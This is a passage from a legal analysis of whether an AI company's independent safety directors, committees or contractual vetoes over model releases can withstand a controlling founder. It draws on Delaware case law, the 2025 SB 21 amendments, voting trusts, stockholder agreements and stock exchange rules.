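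In May 2018 the independent directors of the broadcaster CBS went to court before their controller could remove them. National Amusements, Shari Redstone's family company, was pressing for a merger with Viacom that a special committee of the CBS board opposed. The board planned to pay all shareholders a dividend in voting shares, which would cut National Amusements from 80% of the votes to 17%, according to the Associated Press (2018). *In re CBS Corporation Litigation*, by CBS's lawyers at Ross Aronstam & Moritz, gives the figures as roughly 79% and 20%. CBS asked the Court of Chancery to keep National Amusements from interfering until the board had voted on the dividend.

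In *CBS Corporation, et al. v. National Amusements, Inc., et al.* (2018), the court granted a restraining order on a Wednesday and refused to extend it the next day. Chancellor Bouchard explained that his opinion was short because the parties needed an immediate decision.

Bouchard's reasoning partly favored CBS. He found that it had a colorable claim, one with enough substance to be worth hearing, "particularly given CBS's proclaimed commitment to independent board governance" (quoted in Axios' *Court rules for Shari Redstone, against CBS*, 2018). An AI company that tells investors and customers that independent directors must approve its models would give its safety directors a similar argument, even if the founder has signed nothing. Bouchard also accepted that a board might, in an extreme case, dilute a controller who was threatening to violate fiduciary duties. Harvard Law School Forum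 on Corporate Governance's *Lessons from the CBS-NAI Dispute, Part IV* (2018) recounts that he considered whether such a board should have some "breathing space" to decide. But he also found precedent for a controller's right to act first to protect its control, according to Leisinger's *CBS not entitled to halt controlling shareholder’s efforts to force Viacom merger* (2018).

CBS lost because it could not show irreparable harm. *Controllers* (2018) explains that the court could later remedy any abuse of power by National Amusements. Delaware law also already let the company challenge the removal of directors afterward. The parties settled before any judge decided whether the dividend was valid.

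A model release is harder to reverse than the removal of directors, because a judge can reinstate directors but can't undo the publication of weights. This argument is weaker if the company offers the model only through its own servers, because it can switch the service off, although it can't take back instructions a user has already received.

### The controller who removed a committee's members

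*Sears Hometown* is the closest case to the opening example, and the controller won on the removal. The company had a large chain of small-town stores that lost money and a smaller outlet business that had just become profitable. The investor Edward Lampert controlled the company through funds that held most of its stock. A committee of three independent directors wanted to liquidate the small-town stores within eight weeks and keep the outlets. Their advisers valued the shares under this plan at up to $9.58, when the market price was under $2.

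Lampert thought the plan would be a disaster. It meant breaking the contracts of hundreds of independent dealers, and the advisers had budgeted almost nothing for the resulting claims. He argued with management, then the board, then the committee. The committee asked him for $9.50 a share to buy the whole company and said it would start the liquidation on 15 April 2019 if there was no deal. That day he signed a written consent requiring 90% of the board to approve any such liquidation, in two votes at least thirty business days apart. The consent also removed two of the three committee members, whom he regarded as the main obstacles.

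Laster (2024) concluded in *In re Sears Hometown and Outlet Stores, Inc. Stockholder Litigation* that a controller is free to refuse a change, but one who votes to alter the status quo must not harm the company or its minority shareholders intentionally or through gross negligence. This is a lower standard than a director's, since directors must actively try to serve the company. He rejected both the other shareholders' argument that a controller may never use votes to stop a board from carrying out its plan and the opposite view that controllers can vote however they like.

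To apply it, Laster used enhanced scrutiny, the middle level of judicial review, which judges had previously applied to directors. The controller must prove a legitimate aim, a reasonable basis for believing that action was necessary, and reasonable means. Laster had found no earlier decision that applied this test to a controller's removal of directors. Lampert passed because he had decades of experience in retail, had listened to the committee, and had left the rest of the board alone. The company later tried to liquidate 121 stores in bankruptcy and raised much less than it expected, which also supported him.

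Lampert had to pay $18.3 million in damages for later buying out the minority shareholders at a price that Laster found unfair, not for the removals.

The case suggests that a founder could defend overriding safety directors by reading the test results, arguing with the committee, seeking another opinion, and removing only the directors who are blocking the decision. A court could still distinguish the case, because Lampert was preventing a drastic step by the board, whereas the founder wants to take one over the board's objection. The decision also comes from a single trial judge and leaves some questions open. Zhou (2024) notes that Laster did not say how much intervention triggers enhanced scrutiny, and Dechert's *Delaware Court of Chancery Identifies Fiduciary Duties and Standard of Review* adds that he left open what happens on a "clear day", when the controller acts before any dispute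 has arisen. A founder who removed some members of the safety committee six months before a launch might therefore face a more lenient test.

A harder problem for the safety directors is that the duties Laster describes protect only the company and its minority shareholders. Harm to anyone else matters only if it also hurts the company. A catastrophe could certainly hurt the company, but someone who considers only the share price may accept a small chance of enormous harm to strangers.

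### Who controls the lawsuit

Someone also has to bring the case. Kevin Longino, the one committee member Lampert left in place, considered suing to cancel the new bylaw but decided against it because a case might take a year or more, would be expensive, and might fail. Other shareholders did sue, but the court didn't rule on the removals until more than four and a half years after they happened.

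A new board can also try to drop a case that the old directors have begun. WeWork's board had formed a special committee to deal with its largest investor, SoftBank, and in 2020 that committee sued when SoftBank abandoned a promised purchase of up to $3 billion in WeWork shares. The board then recruited two new directors to a second committee, which concluded that the first had no authority to sue and asked the court to let it withdraw the complaint. In *In re WeWork Litigation* (2020) Bouchard examined the second committee's reasons, found them inadequate and refused. But in a passage that Seitz quotes, he said that judges use the *Schnell* principle "only sparingly", mostly where the ordinary law of fiduciary duty doesn't offer a remedy.

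A safety committee could prepare for this by obtaining clear authority to hire its own lawyers and sue in the company's name. Greco's *A Corporate Governance Solution to the Inefficiencies of Entire Fairness* proposes a charter clause that gives an independent committee sole power over suits brought on the company's behalf, in order to spare companies wasteful litigation. The same clause would let the committee keep a suit over the veto going if the founder couldn't remove its directors, but would make the suit easier to shut down if the founder could.

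### Is it a conflict of interest?

The safety directors would have a much better chance if the court applied entire fairness, Delaware's strictest standard, which requires the controller to prove both a fair process and a fair price. Before 2025, Greco explains, the usual trigger was a transaction with the company that gave the controller a "non-ratable benefit", meaning one that other shareholders did not get in proportion to their shares.

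Replacing directors to launch a product isn't obviously a conflict of interest. The founder isn't buying anything from the company, and all shareholders gain in proportion if the launch raises the share price and lose if it ends in disaster. The directors could argue that the founder alone enjoys other benefits, such as fame or the pleasure of beating a rival. A judge would probably resist that argument, since it would make nearly every ambitious decision by a founder a conflict of interest. *Sears Hometown* leaves some room for less clear conflicts, since Laster applied enhanced scrutiny partly because Lampert's other business dealings with the company could have skewed his judgment.

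The amendments Delaware enacted in March 2025 (SB 21) help controllers even when they have a conflict of interest. According to Morrison Foerster's *M&A Annual Review 2025*, a controller can now protect most conflicted transactions with either approval by a committee of directors the board has found disinterested or a vote of the disinterested shareholders. Previously, the controller needed both to avoid entire fairness review. The committee must know the material facts and act in good faith and without gross negligence. Buyouts that take a company private still require both approvals.

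Bebchuk and Kastiel note that two approving directors are enough, and that the committee doesn't have to hire its own advisers. Judges also can't intervene on equitable grounds once the committee has approved. This lets a founder get around a safety veto by removing the three directors who said no, electing independent replacements, and asking two of them to approve the release. But the committee's approval covers what the company does, and the removed directors can still argue that their removal was a separate act by the founder as a shareholder.

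SB 21 also shields controllers from damages for breaches of the duty of care. This weakens the gross negligence part of the standard in *Sears Hometown*, because a grossly negligent founder would no longer have to pay damages, although a court might still grant an injunction. SB 21 also narrows the definition of a controller. A shareholder who has neither a majority of the votes nor the right to elect most of the board now qualifies only with at least a third of the votes and real managerial power. At Alphabet, Larry Page and Sergey Brin each have less than a third, so neither would be a controller alone. They would owe a controller's duties only if they acted together under some agreement or understanding.

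Shareholders challenged the SB 21 amendments in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy*, a case about a company's deal with its controller. They argued that the legislature had unconstitutionally taken away the Court of Chancery's power to do equity, and that the legislature could not apply the new rules to past transactions. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments in 2026, so safety directors have to treat SB 21 as settled law.

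A challenge would be even harder at SpaceX, which is a Texas corporation. Texas amended its own statute in 2025, and challengers at listed companies must now generally show fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's powers. An honest but reckless decision to release a model would not fall into any of these categories.

### The argument over weaker limits

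Bebchuk and Kastiel expect the new rules to do serious damage. They use a 0-to-1 index of how well a legal system protects investors from self-dealing, and estimate that SB 21 cut Delaware's score from between 0.75 and 0.9 to 0.5. In earlier research, a score 0.25 lower was associated with a stock market about 24% smaller relative to the economy. They are right to warn against treating this as a precise forecast, because the figure comes from comparing countries rather than from observing one state change its law.

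de Fontenay sets out the other side more sympathetically, without claiming to know which effect will dominate. Independent directors own little stock, so they gain little when a bold decision succeeds and face lawsuits and embarrassment when it fails. A founder with control can act faster and may have better ideas. Strict rules might also drive companies to other states or keep them off the stock market altogether, where public investors get nothing. In de Fontenay's view Delaware's judges had not suddenly become stricter. Founders had become stronger, because they could raise huge sums privately and no longer needed a listing on investors' terms.

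Both sides are arguing about the value of shares, but a safety veto is partly meant to protect people who own none. For that purpose, independent directors' timidity is not clearly a defect, because directors with a veto over dangerous releases are supposed to worry more than the founder does. Neither side offers evidence of how well decisive founders judge such dangers.

### The duty to watch for disaster

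Safety directors could also try a claim against the replacements. Under *In re Caremark* (1996) and the decisions that followed it, directors breach their duty of loyalty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board, or if they have a system and consciously ignore its warnings. Plaintiffs rarely win these cases because they must show bad faith, not just poor judgment.

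Two decisions gave the duty more force where a company's main product can kill people. In 2015, contamination at Blue Bell's ice cream plants led to three deaths. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's suit go ahead because the board appeared to have had no committee on food safety and no regular process for discussing it. In the *Boeing* litigation (2021), the Court of Chancery also let a suit go ahead after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and had left the subject largely to management. The directors later settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

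A board that abolishes a safety committee without replacing it would look uncomfortably like Blue Bell's. The directors in the example are in some ways worse off than Blue Bell's, because the company's records already contain the committee's vote and the test results, and a new director who votes for release without reading them has ignored a written warning.

But *Caremark* doesn't require a veto, or any particular structure. If the new board assigns safety to a management team that tests each model and reports every month, it has an oversight system. If it reads the pathogen results and decides that the risk is tolerable, it has made a judgment, and judges seldom punish directors for their judgments, even when the results are terrible. Most successful claims also involve a failure to obey the law. Food and aircraft companies are subject to detailed safety statutes and inspections, and a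 claim against an AI company's directors would likewise be stronger where a law sets requirements for testing or release. Directors may not knowingly break such a law, even if doing so would be profitable.

These suits also provide the wrong kind of remedy. They produce damages, which go to the company, usually years after people have died. The prospect of a suit may make a cautious director refuse to sign on the day of the launch, which has some value, but it won't stop a board that is determined to proceed.

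### Two founders

The outcome in the opening example could depend on the founder's reasons. In one version, the founder has read the test report, met the committee, and heard from an outside laboratory that the model adds little to what a trained biologist could find in textbooks. The committee is unpersuaded, and the founder removes it.

The founder's best argument is that investors bought their shares knowing that Delaware law lets a majority remove directors without cause. If they had wanted directors whom the founder couldn't remove, they could have asked for that in the charter. A judge who reinstated these three directors would be inventing a protection that nobody bargained for, to settle a scientific dispute that judges are badly placed to settle. The founder can also point to Lampert, who overrode a careful committee and was right.

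The directors' best reply doesn't require the judge to agree with them about pathogens. The company created the committee for cases where the founder wanted to launch and the evidence looked bad, and the founder abolished it when such a case arose. An unnecessary month's delay would cost the company some revenue, but no later judgment could repair the harm if the founder is wrong. The directors would therefore ask the judge to block the model's release until a short trial, where the founder would have to justify the removal under enhanced scrutiny.

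That argument gives them a real chance of a temporary restraining order, but they would probably lose at trial. The founder has a plausible aim, some evidence and a record of having listened, which is about what Lampert had. The result could change if the founder had refused to look at the report, because the decision would then have no reasonable basis.

In the other version, the founder privately owns a robotics company that will receive $300 million from a customer if the model is on the market by 31 March. The directors don't know this. The founder tells them that their caution is unscientific, and removes them on 2 March.

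Now the founder has a benefit that other shareholders don't share, has hidden it from the board, and has given a false reason for acting. The case looks much more like Black's than Lampert's. A judge could find that the stated aim was a pretext and cancel the removals as a breach of loyalty. SB 21's protection is unlikely to help the founder, because the replacement directors could not have known the material facts when they approved the release.

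A better-advised founder would disclose the robotics contract and let two new independent directors vote. The old directors would then have to show that the new ones acted in bad faith or with gross negligence. They might succeed if the new directors approved in one afternoon what three colleagues had unanimously refused. If the new directors took two weeks and hired an expert, the founder's private motive might not affect the outcome.

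### What could arrive in time

A temporary restraining order is the only remedy fast enough for a same-day removal. The CBS directors got one that lasted a day, so the court can move that quickly, but they had gone to court before their controller acted. If safety directors wait until the founder's consent arrives, they would be starting at ten in the morning, with no complaint and perhaps no lawyer, to stop a launch at three. They need to have the papers ready before they vote against a release.

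When people dispute who a company's directors are, the Court of Chancery often orders the company to do nothing outside the ordinary course of business until the court rules. Releasing a model may well be ordinary business for an AI company, so that order might not stop a release. Anyone challenging the removal would also need to ask for an order that names the model and covers publication of its weights, access through the company's servers, and transfers to affiliates.

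Once an order is in place, the court can reach a full decision fairly quickly. In Black's case, the committee adopted its rights plan on 25 January 2004, and Strine ruled on 26 February after a three-day trial. If the founder of a listed company needed a written consent to replace directors, the federal notice period of 20 to 30 days would cover most of that time.

Even if the court ruled entirely against the founder, the founder would still hold 60% of the votes. The judge could restore the three directors and bar the release that the founder had pursued for private gain. But at the next annual meeting, the founder could disclose everything, nominate three other people, and elect them.

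## Can a contract hold the founder or the company to the veto?

A contract can hold the company to a safety veto even after the founder has replaced the board, because cancelling it takes the other party's consent. Suppose the company in the example has promised a foundation that it won't release a model over the safety committee's objection. The founder can still remove five directors on Tuesday morning, and the new board can dissolve the committee, but the promise still binds the company unless the foundation releases it. The new directors have to keep the promise, renegotiate it or break it.

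A contract also survives a merger with an empty subsidiary. Such a merger can replace the whole charter and so defeat many charter clauses, but the surviving company takes on the old company's obligations. A contract is weaker, though, than a charter clause that takes away the officers' authority to release a model, because it leaves them that authority and makes using it a breach. If the foundation can't get a court order before the launch, it may be left with a claim for damages but no measurable loss.

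### Two different promises

A lasting veto needs promises from both the company and the founder. The company can promise not to release a model without approval, but that promise doesn't bind the founder, who can still vote out the directors who give the approval. The founder can separately promise to vote for the safety directors and against any change to their powers. The company's promise is still needed because the founder's doesn't stop the company's officers from releasing a model while those directors are in office. The founder's promise can cover only votes as a shareholder, since directors have to use their own judgment when a question comes up.

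In a voting agreement, the founder keeps the shares and promises to vote them a certain way. Section 218 of the Delaware Code recognises such agreements between two or more shareholders, so the foundation should own at least one share. If the founder breaks the agreement, the foundation has to sue. In the classic case, which involved the Ringling Bros. circus, two shareholders had agreed to vote together and let an arbitrator settle their disagreements, but one side ignored the arbitrator at the 1946 annual meeting. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the agreement and refused to count the votes cast in breach of it. The same remedy would defeat a founder's attempt to remove safety directors, if the court granted it before the launch.

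An irrevocable proxy gives someone else the right to cast the founder's votes. Under section 212, the proxy must state that it is irrevocable, and the holder must have a legally sufficient interest in the shares or the corporation. A lender who has taken the shares as collateral has such an interest. It is less clear whether a public safety foundation does, even if it owns one token share.

A voting trust is the strongest of these devices. The founder keeps the right to the dividends but transfers legal title to the shares to a trustee, who votes them. The founder in the example then couldn't use those shares to sign Tuesday's consent. The trust agreement can require the trustee to follow the founder's wishes on everything except the safety directors and their veto. High-vote shares often convert to ordinary ones when their owner transfers them, so the charter may need an exception for the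 trust.

The founder doesn't have to put every share into the trust. Removing directors takes more than half of all the votes. If the founder has a fraction f of the votes, puts a fraction g into the trust, and the trustee refuses to support a removal, the founder needs more than

(0.5 − f + g) / (1 − f)

of everyone else's votes. A founder with 60% who puts in 20 percentage points needs over a quarter of the other votes, and one who puts in 30 points needs over half. With 50 points in the trust, the founder can't remove a safety director without the trustee, even if every other shareholder agrees.

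The entities that hold the founder's shares also have to sign the voting agreement. Meta disclosed that Mark Zuckerberg approved its new charter in October 2026 with votes from seven holding companies. An agreement that he signed only in his own name might not cover most of his votes.

### The Moelis agreement

The main legal fight over such contracts concerned one that protected a founder. Ken Moelis held 96.8% of the votes in his investment bank, Moelis & Company, when it went public in April 2014, according to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026). He could already choose every director. One day before trading began, he and the company signed a stockholder agreement, a contract between a company and its shareholders about how the company is governed. The agreement also gave him power over the board's own decisions.

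The board needed the founder's written consent for eighteen categories of action. He could name a majority of the directors, and the board couldn't grow beyond eleven seats. Every committee had to include a proportionate number of his candidates. The board would have needed his permission to create a safety committee of three independent directors. These rights didn't depend on his holding a majority of the votes, and he later lost that majority.

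A pension fund sued in March 2023, and in February 2024 Laster held much of the agreement invalid. He found that it was an internal governance arrangement, which has to respect the board's authority under section 141(a), because the only parties were the company, its founder and entities he controlled, no commercial deal lay behind it, and the board couldn't end it. The bank had argued that courts couldn't distinguish the agreement from ordinary commercial contracts that also limit what a board can do, such as exclusive supply deals, so either all such contracts were lawful or none were. Laster replied that the difference was easy to recognize.

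Laster then asked whether the agreement substantially restricted the directors' judgment. The eighteen consent rights clearly did, because they covered nearly everything a board does, and they would still have done so if rewritten as vetoes. He also struck down the committee rule, the cap on the board's size, and the duties to recommend the founder's candidates and fill vacancies with them. He let the founder keep the right to name candidates and have the company nominate them.

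Laster ruled on the eighteen rights together and left open whether a smaller set might be lawful. A single veto over model releases might have passed his test. But at a company whose main business is releasing models, that veto would cover much of what the board does.

Delaware's legislature responded later in 2024 with section 122(18), which expressly allows such agreements. It didn't apply to the *Moelis* case, which was already under way, so the appeal continued. On 20 January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed Laster's ruling. Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss explain in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* that the court found the terms voidable, not void. Nobody can ratify a void act, and a challenger can attack it at any time, but a challenge to a voidable act can fail because of defences such as laches, or unreasonable delay. The pension fund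 had waited nearly nine years without a good explanation, so it lost. The court never decided whether the agreement had violated section 141(a).

O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026) explain in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund* that a challenger who claims a contract is void has to show that the company had no lawful means of achieving the same result. Moelis could have put his rights in the charter, so his contract was at worst voidable. A charter can contain a safety veto, so a contract for the same veto should also be at worst voidable.

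Laster applied the new test in June 2026 in *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance*, while approving a class action settlement. According to LexBlog's *Chancerys deep doctrinal dive into the definition of voidable v void* (2026), he concluded that the Supreme Court had implicitly rejected the idea that boards have a core of power that even a charter can't regulate. That conclusion strengthens the case for a charter that takes release decisions away from the board. Laster also said the effect on other section 141(a) disputes would be harder to predict.

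In 2024 Laster left open challenges to particular uses of some of the rights he upheld. Neither later decision settled when such a challenge would succeed, and *Goosehead* did not rule on how anyone had used a consent right. A foundation that withheld approval to extract a donation from the company would risk such a challenge.

### What section 122(18) allows

A Delaware company can now sign a governance contract with any current or prospective shareholder, for whatever minimum consideration the board sets. In the contract, the company can promise not to take specified actions, or not to take them without approval. The Delaware Code allows that approval to come from "1 or more persons or bodies", including current or future directors, so the approver doesn't have to be the shareholder who signs. For example, a foundation with one share could sign a contract that requires approval from the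 three safety directors, or from a panel of biologists who own no shares.

Under the statute, a company can't do by contract what it couldn't do in its charter. For example, the company probably couldn't promise that its shareholders would never remove the safety directors, because a charter generally can't take away the majority's right to remove directors who stand for election every year. This is another reason to get a separate promise from the founder. Directors still owe fiduciary duties when they decide to sign such a contract.

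The founder could also try to exploit the rule that a contract term isn't enforceable against the company if it contradicts the charter. A friendly board and the founder could amend the charter to let the chief executive release any model without anyone's approval, then argue that the contract contradicts it. Under the statute, a charter clause that merely empowers the directors to do something doesn't create a contradiction, but an amendment written to defeat the contract might. The contract should therefore forbid such amendments, and the founder should promise to vote against them.

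A contract with someone who owns no shares falls outside section 122(18) and depends on the company's general power to make contracts, which lenders and suppliers routinely rely on. A data centre operator could agree to run only models the safety directors have approved, and a court would probably treat this as a commercial term. A promise to an outside foundation that does no business with the company looks more like the *Moelis* agreement. Selling the foundation a share avoids this problem by bringing the contract within section 122(18).

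### When the other party is a safety body

Founders and early investors already use these contracts widely. In *Contractual Control in Dual-Class Corporations*, Shobe and Shobe studied dual-class companies that went public from 2000 to 2021 and found that more than a quarter gave insiders significant contractual control rights on top of their high-vote shares. Rights over board seats were the most common. Some contracts also let insiders veto decisions such as borrowing, issuing stock or hiring a chief executive. In one of the paper's examples, the drug company Eli Lilly listed its animal health business, Elanco, and kept the right to put a director on every committee except audit while it held at least 10% of Elanco's voting shares.

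They suggest that insiders want contracts partly to keep control after their extra votes expire, and partly to extend it to decisions that shareholders don't vote on. A safety body would want a contract for the second reason, since shareholders don't vote on whether to release a model.

The study shows that investors will buy shares in companies with contracts like these. It is much weaker evidence that a contract would bind a founder, because these contracts protect insiders. In *Moelis*, the founder and the company defended the agreement together against a pension fund. If the contract is with a safety body, the company will instead be trying to escape it, and the founder will choose the directors who instruct the company's lawyers.

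Ordinary damages would hardly deter the company from overriding a foundation's veto over a model. An investor who loses a veto over a merger can usually show a financial loss, but the foundation can't, even if the model harms thousands of people, because those people suffer the harm rather than the foundation.

Venture investors are an obvious counterparty because they own shares and can pay lawyers, but they also profit from a successful launch, so they may waive the veto when it matters most. A foundation doesn't have that conflict unless it depends on the company or the founder for money. If it does, the founder may be able to get both parties to sign an amendment.

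### What Meta's directors got from Zuckerberg

Meta's share plan of October 2026 is a recent example of independent directors bargaining with a founder. Under the plan, every shareholder gets one nonvoting Class C share for each share they own. Zuckerberg can sell some of his new shares without losing votes, for example to pay a proposed California wealth tax. *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026) reported that the plan would let him sell about $23.8 billion of stock at once.

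Three directors, Robert Kimmitt, Charlie Songhurst and Tony Xu, negotiated for the company as a special committee. According to the shareholders' complaint, which draws on Meta's filing, Zuckerberg opened in August by asking for 20 Class C shares for every existing share, plus a pay package. The committee called this excessive and offered a dividend just large enough to cover his tax bill, payable only if the tax passed. The final plan gives one share now and allows further Class C dividends if Meta's stock price reaches targets that the company calls "extraordinary".

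The complaint alleges that Zuckerberg "bullied" the committee by threatening to block Meta from issuing new voting shares and to leave California. The plaintiffs call the second threat empty because the tax applies to anyone who lived there on 1 January 2026. They also dispute the directors' independence, pointing out that Xu gave at least $2 million to a campaign against the tax. No court has ruled on these allegations, and Meta says it will fight the case. Gerut (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* that Meta could have raised about $700 billion by selling equity before he lost his majority. So Meta could have kept raising money with ordinary voting shares for a long time, as long as he didn't block them.

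Zuckerberg also signed a Founder Alignment Agreement with the company, which restricts when he and related holders can sell Class C shares and governs the later dividends. In return for the deal, he must stay for eight years (Dina, 2026, *Zuckerberg would be ‘paying to serve’ under wealth tax, Meta says*). The agreement gives nobody a say over AI releases, but it shows that a founder with a majority of the votes will sign a contract limiting what he can do with his own shares when he wants something from the board.

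The committee had bargaining power because Zuckerberg couldn't create the new shares unless the board approved a charter amendment. Its members could have asked for a safety veto in return for their support. Such opportunities are rare, because a founder who just wants to launch a model usually needs nothing from independent directors.

Shareholders sued on 27 October. The Court of Chancery rejected Meta's request for a full trial before the plan took effect and at first planned an injunction hearing for early January (Law360, *Meta Share Plan Fight Gets January Injunction Hearing*). Meta then agreed not to issue the shares while the litigation continues. The ten suits have been combined into one case, with a trial in April 2027 (Scott, 2026, *April Delaware Trial Will Decide Whether Meta Can Shield Zuckerberg’s Voting Power*). The new charter will still take effect on 19 January (Dobler,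 2026, *Meta setzt die Ausgabe der C-Aktien während der Klagen aus*).

In 2016, Facebook (now Meta) proposed nonvoting shares that would have let Zuckerberg give away stock and keep control. Fortune (2016) reported a shareholder's complaint that the board committee "did not bargain hard", and text messages between Zuckerberg and a director later became evidence. Facebook dropped the plan in 2017, shortly before a trial. Private messages can therefore reveal weak bargaining, but only after someone sues and obtains them.

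In October 2026 the Court of Chancery blocked a similar plan at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, to restructure its shares so that its two founders would keep control. Laster found a reasonable chance that shareholders could prove the special committee had acted to appease the founders, according to Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization*. He accepted that the directors were independent and had not been negligent, but SB 21 also requires good faith, and he thought the committee might have had a "controlled mindset".

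In *Cloudflare’s appeal won’t fix what’s broken in Delaware’s Chancery Court* (2026), Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Tian object that bad faith in Delaware has always meant knowing misconduct, and that Laster inferred it from scraps such as the directors' use of the messaging app Signal and a chief executive's temper. The older cases support them. But a committee can complete every step of a negotiation while treating the founder's wishes as fixed, and a test limited to knowing misconduct would miss this. Cloudflare has asked the Delaware Supreme Court for a fast appeal, according to Cedar News' *Cloudflare Asks Top Delaware Court to Revive Stock Restructuring* (2026). If the court accepts Laster's reading, a founder who replaces safety directors with two agreeable independent ones will have more trouble using their approval as a defense.

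### Ben & Jerry's and its owners

For a quarter of a century, Ben & Jerry's has had a mission board created by contract. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to an independent board whose members would choose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. Because Unilever owned the company, the board's power depended on that agreement.

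For two decades, Unilever and the independent board of Ben & Jerry's kept their disagreements private. In 2021 the board announced it would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Unilever objected, then faced boycotts and lawsuits, and American state pension funds withdrew almost $1 billion. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the board had tried to prevent.

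Unilever got around the independent board without removing any directors. It argued that the purchase agreement had left financial and operational decisions to the parent, and it transferred the disputed rights to a business the board couldn't control. The board sued, but a federal judge refused an injunction because the board hadn't shown irreparable harm, and the sides settled. An AI company could use the same approach by calling a release a commercial decision and licensing the weights to someone else.

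Unilever got its way on the Israeli licence, but the settlement didn't end the conflict. Unilever later replaced the chief executive, David Stever, and Ben & Jerry's said the reason was his support for its political activism. Co-founder Jerry Greenfield quit in 2025. Unilever then spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. In December 2025 Magnum, the new parent, changed who could sit on the board meant to restrain it. It introduced a nine-year limit on the independent directors' terms, which made the board's chair and two other members ineligible to stay.

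Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School use this history as a warning to AI companies. According to Gioino (2026) in *Harvard Law*, they argue that mission guardians can hurt investors and still achieve the opposite of what they want. Fried objects that the directors could do whatever they liked, however much it cost Unilever, and that nobody could easily remove them. Unilever lost between $20 billion and $26 billion in market value in the six months after the boycott decision. Little of that loss may be due to the boycott, since Unilever also made a badly received bid for GSK's consumer health business in that period. But the one company the board wanted to exclude did end up with the licence.

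Fried would let investors remove guardians who go too far. That would make sense for a board that can take any public position in the name of a social mission. A safety body that can only refuse to approve a release has much less room to harm the company, and letting investors remove it would give a founder with most of the votes an obvious way to escape the veto. The Israeli episode better supports giving the body a narrow power and blocking ways around it.

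### A workable clause

A contract for the company in the example could contain something like this:

> The Company will not Release a Covered Model, or allow any affiliate or licensee to do so, until two of the three Safety Directors approve in writing. The Company will give them the complete test results at least 21 days before the planned Release. Silence is a refusal. If a Safety Director leaves office without the Foundation's written agreement, the Foundation's technical panel will take over all approvals. The Foundation, and anyone who was a Safety Director when the Company submitted the model, may enforce this clause by injunction.

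The foundation should own a share, so that section 122(18) applies, and neither the founder nor the company should choose its trustees. The sentence about departing directors removes most of the founder's reason to fire them, because approval would pass to people the founder can't fire. Former directors get their own right to sue in case the foundation hesitates.

The approval requirement should apply before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. If it applied only after a failed safety test, the founder's staff could avoid it by choosing easier tests. "Covered Model" could mean any model that is materially more capable than the last one the directors approved, so routine updates would not require approval. "Release" should be defined as broadly as it would be in a charter, and should also cover access through the company's servers. Neither side should be able to argue, as Unilever did,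 that the decision belongs to a different category.

The main remedy has to be an order that stops the launch. The company should agree in advance that a breach would cause irreparable harm, the point on which the CBS directors lost. Delaware judges often accept such a clause, although it doesn't bind them. A large fixed payment is less reliable, because courts won't enforce a penalty out of proportion to the likely loss. It also deters the founder less than its size suggests, since a founder with 13.5% of the shares bears only $135 million of a $1 billion payment. A better deterrent would be for the founder to agree that, after a breach, the trustee of the voting trust will vote all of the founder's shares independently for two years.

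Both parties have to sign any amendment, which protects the veto only while the foundation stays independent. The contract can require 60 days' public notice of a change and prevent the change from applying to any model the company has already submitted for approval. It should bind successors, and the founder's holding companies should sign a matching voting agreement on the same day. Bankruptcy would still be a danger, because a bankrupt company can often reject its contracts and leave the other side with a claim for money.

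The foundation also has to be able to afford enforcement. The legal bill in *Moelis* was $6 million, though the case never went to trial. In *Goosehead*, Laster observed that some lawyers now charge around $3,000 an hour, according to LexBlog. At that rate, ten lawyers working twelve hours a day for a month would cost $10.8 million. When it signs, the company should put at least $20 million in escrow, commit to topping it up, and let the foundation draw on it without the board's approval. Otherwise, the founder's new directors would decide during a dispute whether to pay the foundation's legal bills.

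## What do the stock exchanges require and forbid?

A listed company agrees by contract to follow its stock exchange's rules, and a founder can't repeal those rules by winning a vote. But neither the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) nor Nasdaq requires a safety committee or protects one from a controlling shareholder. Both require an audit committee, even at a company with a controlling shareholder. Both also restrict changes to shareholders' voting rights after listing, which can stop a company from adding a safety share.

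### Independent directors and the controlled-company exemption

In its listing manual, the NYSE (2026) requires a majority of independent directors. It also requires committees made up entirely of independent directors to handle board nominations, the chief executive's pay and the audit. Nasdaq's rules are similar, but they let the independent directors choose nominees by majority vote without forming a committee.

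The board itself decides whether a director is independent, by finding that the director has no material relationship with the company. Some ties automatically rule a director out, such as a job at the company within the past three years, or more than $120,000 in pay from it (apart from directors' fees) in any twelve months of that period. Owning a lot of stock does not automatically rule a director out, because the NYSE's concern is "independence from management". A director elected by the founder's votes can therefore count as independent.

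The exchange's independence test also matters in Delaware courts. Since SB 21, Delaware law has presumed that a listed company's director is disinterested if the board finds that the director meets that test with respect to both the company and its controller. A founder who replaces three safety directors can therefore choose successors whose independence is hard to challenge.

The NYSE exempts controlled companies, such as the one in the example, from its requirements for a majority of independent directors, a nominating committee and a pay committee. These companies only have to disclose which exemptions they use. Anthropic also expects to list on Nasdaq as a controlled company, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). If the controller's share of the votes later falls to half or less, an NYSE company has a year to appoint a majority of independent directors.

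The exemption doesn't cover the audit committee, which needs at least three members, all independent. At the company in the example, the founder could fill the other six seats with executives and friends. Neither exchange makes any committee responsible for product safety. The NYSE manual requires the audit committee to discuss the company's policies on risk, but it leaves assessing and managing those risks to the chief executive and senior managers.

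### The committee a founder can't abolish

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which ordered the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to make the exchanges refuse to list any company without an independent audit committee. The SEC did so in Rule 10A-3. It had encouraged such committees since 1940, and exchanges first required them in the 1970s, according to the SEC's *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* (2003).

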